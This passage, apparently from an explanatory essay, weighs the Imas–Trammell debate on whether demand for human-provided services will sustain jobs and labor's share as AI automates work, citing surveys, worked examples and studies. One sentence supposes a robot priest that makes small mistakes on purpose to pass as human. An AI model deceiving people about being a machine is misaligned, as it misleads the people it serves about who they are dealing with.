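| Rises tenfold to 100 | 1% |

With a fixed list of products, Imas's conclusion follows easily. But the ceiling rises when someone invents a product that no amount of the old goods could replace, and if the ceiling more than triples, the human share falls.

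Trammell thinks history looks more like the bottom of the table. As people grew richer, they spent money on cars and phones, though an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that they would one day have all the horses, cheese and yurts they wanted and spend everything else on singers. Trammell reads Hubmer's work the same way. Richer households favored labor-intensive goods, but the US labor share fell because technology created more uses for capital, which outweighed the effect of rising incomes.

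Trammell's other example is Coca-Cola. The company can limit the supply of its original drink to keep the price up, which workers as a whole cannot do with their labor. Yet the drink's share of US soda sales fell from over 50 percent in 1940 to under 20 percent, as rivals and Coca-Cola itself introduced new drinks.

Singers are a narrow comparison for a sector that includes schools and hospitals, which have taken a growing share of spending. Trammell responds that teachers and nurses did well because nothing else could do their work, and he expects that advantage to disappear. He grants that some preferences for human work may last, since people pay more to watch humans play chess than to watch computers play.

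### The buyer's time

Human services also use up the buyer's time. Trammell argues that as machine-made entertainment improves, spending an evening at a human performer's concert means giving up something better, so some people might not go even if it were free.

Buyers' limited time restricts the number of jobs as well as the amount of spending. If half of all adults worked 30 hours a week giving one-to-one services, such as therapy or tutoring, the average adult would have to receive 15 hours of them a week, or more than two hours a day. Performances take up much more of buyers' time per hour of work. A pianist playing to 500 people takes up 500 hours of their time for each hour on stage.

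Cooks, gardeners and potters don't have this problem, because they can work without the customer there. Caring for people who need company all day is another exception. If Trammell is right about time, these jobs could employ far more people than live performance, though he notes that a handmade chair still takes up space that a more comfortable one could fill.

People may also bid up the price of other scarce things, such as land, beaches and historical artifacts. Or they may spend more on contests such as lawsuits and advertising, where rivals try to outspend each other. Mining alone makes up 1.2 percent of US output, slightly more than the 1.1 percent for arts, entertainment and recreation.

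### What data would decide between them

Imas and Trammell debated the question in Dwarkesh Patel's *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*. Imas, who directs economics research on advanced AI at Google DeepMind, said that economists lack the data to forecast the outcome. He wants surveys that offer buyers different versions of the same service, including one done entirely by machines and one in which a person does a single task. A patient might choose between a fully automated clinic and one where a doctor delivers the diagnosis. The difference in what people would pay, multiplied across services, would give a first estimate of the relational sector's size.

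Economists would also need to know how this difference changes with income. If people earning $50,000 a year and people earning $200,000 both pay a 20 percent premium for a human doctor, rising incomes alone will not increase the sector's share. Real purchases would be better evidence than surveys, because readers' stated support for human authors was a poor predictor of their bids.

As Patel pointed out, none of this would capture goods that do not exist yet. To test Trammell's claim, researchers could compare households with the same real income in different decades. If families on $80,000 in today's money spent 30 percent on services provided by people in 1990 and spend 25 percent now, new products have probably drawn spending away from those services, although changes in prices would complicate the comparison. Researchers could also measure what share of spending goes to products launched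 in the past ten years and how much labor goes into those products.

The evidence favors Trammell on the labor share but doesn't refute Imas's narrower claim that a substantial sector will remain. How much the disagreement matters to workers depends on how fast the economy grows.

### Share and level

Suppose an economy produces 100 units of output a year, adjusted for prices, and pays 60 of them to workers. Machines then take over all work except what buyers want people to do, and output grows to 1,000. If 5 percent of that output goes to workers, they get 50 units, and if 10 percent does, they get 100. Labor's share falls far below 60 percent in both cases, but workers as a group are better off than before in the second.

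If workers earn 60 out of an output of 100 and output grows tenfold, they need a 6 percent share to earn the same 60. They need 30 percent if output doubles and 0.6 percent if it grows a hundredfold. The most dangerous outcome for workers is therefore automation that replaces a lot of labor without adding much output. Patel calls this the "messy middle", a term from the researcher Molly Kinder. Trammell thinks it is possible but unlikely, because technology able to replace so many workers would probably also make the economy grow quickly.

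These totals don't determine how many people have jobs. If the economy has 100 workers, each earned 0.6 at the start. With 50 units to share, all 100 could work for 0.5 each, a pay cut of 17 percent. Or 25 could earn 2 each, more than three times the old wage, while the other 75 earned nothing. With 100 units, everyone could work and earn 1, a raise of two thirds. The money would be shared among many people if almost anyone could do the jobs, but most of it would go to a few stars if the jobs depended on fame.

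The example also assumes that workers receive everything buyers spend on human-provided work, but a theater, for instance, also has to pay for its building and lights. In US arts, entertainment and recreation, wages come to less than 0.6 percent of national output, or at most 55 percent of the sector's own output. At that rate, human-provided services would have to make up about 11 percent of national output, rather than 6 percent, for labor to keep its 60 units.

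The US has already seen a milder version of a falling labor share with rising pay. The share fell from 67.8 percent in 1987 to 58.4 percent in 2019 while average real wages rose, according to *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026). Autor and Kausik estimate that the decline in the share contributed about 16 percent of US wage growth between 1954 and 2019, because the automation behind it raised output enough to more than offset workers' smaller share.

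That estimate assumes competitive markets. If employers or dominant companies took a larger cut instead, a falling labor share would have lowered wages. A fall of 9 points is also weak evidence about the effects of a fall to 5 percent. Even if pay rises, the gap between workers and owners becomes enormous. If labor receives 100 units out of 1,000, workers' income rises from 60 to 100 while owners' income grows from 40 to 900.

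### Jobs that people want to keep human

Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, call jobs that survive only because buyers prefer a person "nostalgic jobs", and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. They say such jobs can keep people employed only if buyers can tell humans from machines, still prefer humans when machines do the work better, and have enough income to pay.

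People might not recognize a robot priest as a robot, since it could make small mistakes on purpose to pass as human. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that buyers will pay more for goods that carry proof of human origin, but proof costs money and people fake it, as the makers of handloom saris have found. The preference for human work may itself weaken if an artificial judge proves fairer than a human one, or a robot car kills fewer people than a human driver.

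Even if buyers meet all three conditions, the pay may be low. Korinek and Juelfs imagine an economy where one person has to switch on the machines every morning. Human labor is essential, but if everyone competes for that one job, the wage can fall below what a person needs to live on. Wages for nostalgic jobs could fall the same way if there are too few of these jobs for the people who want them.

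Moral objections, as well as buyers' taste, can keep a job human. *What will remain for people to do* distinguishes tasks where people like a human process from tasks where they think a human is morally required. The distinction matters because moral objections can become law. If voters forbid AI judges, for example, human judges keep their jobs even when defendants would prefer an AI.

Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School surveyed 2,357 adults about 940 occupations to find out where Americans draw this line, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. Each person judged a sample of occupations twice, first with today's AI in mind and then imagining AI that did the job better and more cheaply than people. They also rated how morally repugnant it would be to use AI in each job.

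Respondents supported automating 30 percent of the occupations with current AI and 58 percent with the better version. About 12 percent stayed off-limits because people found automating them morally wrong. marketdesigner's *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026) gives average repugnance scores on a scale from 1 to 7, including 5.91 for clergy, 5.86 for childcare workers and 5.52 for athletes, but 2.52 for switchboard operators and 2.17 for file clerks.

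For about 30 percent of occupations, respondents were not ready to support automation but did not find it repugnant. SUFE's *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026), which reprints a Harvard Business School article, lists bakers among the jobs that respondents did not support automating even when the AI was better. People who give that answer in a survey may still buy bread from an automated bakery if it is cheaper.

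The 12 percent is a share of occupations, not jobs. Childcare employs far more people than the clergy, so the share of jobs could be higher or lower. The survey collected 23,570 ratings, or about 25 per occupation, so the position of any single occupation is uncertain. Riley notes that the questions were hypothetical, that nobody rated their own job, and that people may feel differently once automation begins. Respondents also didn't have to pay for their preferences, so the survey is better evidence of which jobs voters might protect than of which ones buyers would pay to keep.

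### Who could do the jobs

Imas estimates that the services he counts as relational employ nearly 50 million people in the United States. That is about a third of US jobs and far more than any craft industry could employ. But the estimate includes everyone in those sectors, even workers who never meet customers, such as hospital billing clerks and dishwashers.

He told Patel that a job belongs in the relational sector if customers will pay for a person to do even one part of it, such as a doctor explaining a diagnosis while machines handle the paperwork. That preserves the occupation, but not necessarily the number of jobs. Suppose buyers want a person for only 20 percent of the work these 50 million people do. If they buy no more of that work than they do now, it would support 10 million full-time jobs. To support all 50 million, they would have to buy five times as much, with smaller classes,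 longer medical visits and more staff in every nursing home. People might well want that, but someone would have to pay for the extra hours of work.

Imas responds to the objection that not everyone can be an artist by arguing that most of these jobs need someone whose involvement makes a customer feel looked after. Many people can do that, but someone who has spent 20 years as an accountant may not want to become a childcare worker, and may not be good at it. Nurses and therapists also need years of training and a license.

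Past growth has not created openings evenly across skill levels. *The Income Channel to Labor-Market Polarization* finds that the sectors people spend more on as they get richer rely mainly on high-skilled and low-skilled workers. Between 1980 and 2016, this shift in spending accounted for 26 percent of the rise in high-skilled workers' share of hours and 51 percent of the rise in low-skilled workers' share. The share worked by middle-skilled workers, such as clerks, fell. If that continues, many displaced office workers will have to choose between long training and lower pay, as the telephone operators did.

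In Friis and Riley's survey, occupations where the public resists AI tend to pay more and employ more White workers and more women than other occupations. Protecting only those jobs would leave many lower-paid workers exposed to automation.

Pay also depends on how many people want this kind of work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* suggests that mentoring and teaching can earn a premium because people enjoy helping others learn. That enjoyment could equally lower pay, since more people would offer to do the work for little. But if people had income from shares or a state benefit, some would choose not to work, and employers would have to pay the rest more. Korinek and Juelfs make this point about benefits in general, and argue that it may be best for people to stop working as machines produce more, provided they have another income.

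### Who would buy

People need income to buy human services, and in a highly automated economy most income goes to the owners of machines. In the earlier example, the economy produces 1,000 units of output, of which workers earn 100 and owners 900. If workers spend a fifth of their pay on each other's services, they cover 20 units of their own earnings. The owners have to cover the other 80 by spending about 9 percent of their income on human services. But if the owners invest 600 in more machines and spend only 300, those 80 units are about 27 percent of their spending.

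Owners may prefer to keep investing. In the debate, Patel pointed out that Mark Zuckerberg hires martial arts instructors and dancers but keeps most of his wealth in Meta's stock. Trammell adds that rich people can compete for status by owning things, such as sports teams and rocket companies, or by being the richest. Those who never tire of accumulating will save the most, so over time they will own more of the economy. Imas replied that returns on investment fall as capital accumulates, which gives owners more reason to spend, and that tycoons have historically built libraries. Trammell's argument seems stronger if owners live much longer or leave their wealth to trusts that keep reinvesting it, because in the past heirs and foundations usually spent it.

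Even a billionaire who spends freely has only 24 hours a day. A thousand people with a million dollars each can use far more tutors and trainers than one person with a billion, though the billionaire can keep hiring gardeners and buying handmade furniture. Spreading the ownership of machines widely would therefore probably support more jobs in services that need the buyer's attention.

Governments can also buy human work. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models an economy in which public services use more labor than the private sector does. Suppose labor receives 60 percent of spending on public services and 10 percent of spending on everything else. If public services grow from 20 to 30 percent of the economy, labor's share of all income rises from 20 to 25 percent. A government that taxed machine owners and hired more teachers could therefore keep many people in work without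 relying on the owners' tastes, as long as it did not automate the schools too.

### Poorer countries

Imas says his argument works best for rich countries, where rising incomes can pay for human services. Many poorer countries have grown by making things for richer ones. If machines in the United States can make shirts more cheaply than workers in Bangladesh, the Bangladeshi factories lose their customers. Barbers near those factories lose customers too, because laid-off workers have less to spend on haircuts, even if they would still prefer a human barber.

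The similar results for Indian and American households suggest that people in poorer countries would also shift toward services if their incomes rose. But it is unclear where that income would come from, because services such as haircuts and music lessons are hard to export. Tourism and handmade goods bring in foreign money, but they depend on rich buyers' tastes and may pay very little, as Indian weavers have found.

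Imas told Patel that economists have paid too little attention to this question. He sees some hope in AI models that anyone can download, which might let countries skip a stage of development, much as Nigerians took up mobile banking faster than Germans. Trammell thinks poorer countries should start investing now in the companies that stand to gain from AI, through national funds or subsidies for citizens who buy shares. He thinks fast growth could turn small savings into large ones.

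At a return of 30 percent a year, $200 grows to about $2,800 in ten years, and $50,000 grows to almost $690,000. A family that starts with little would gain something but still fall further behind.
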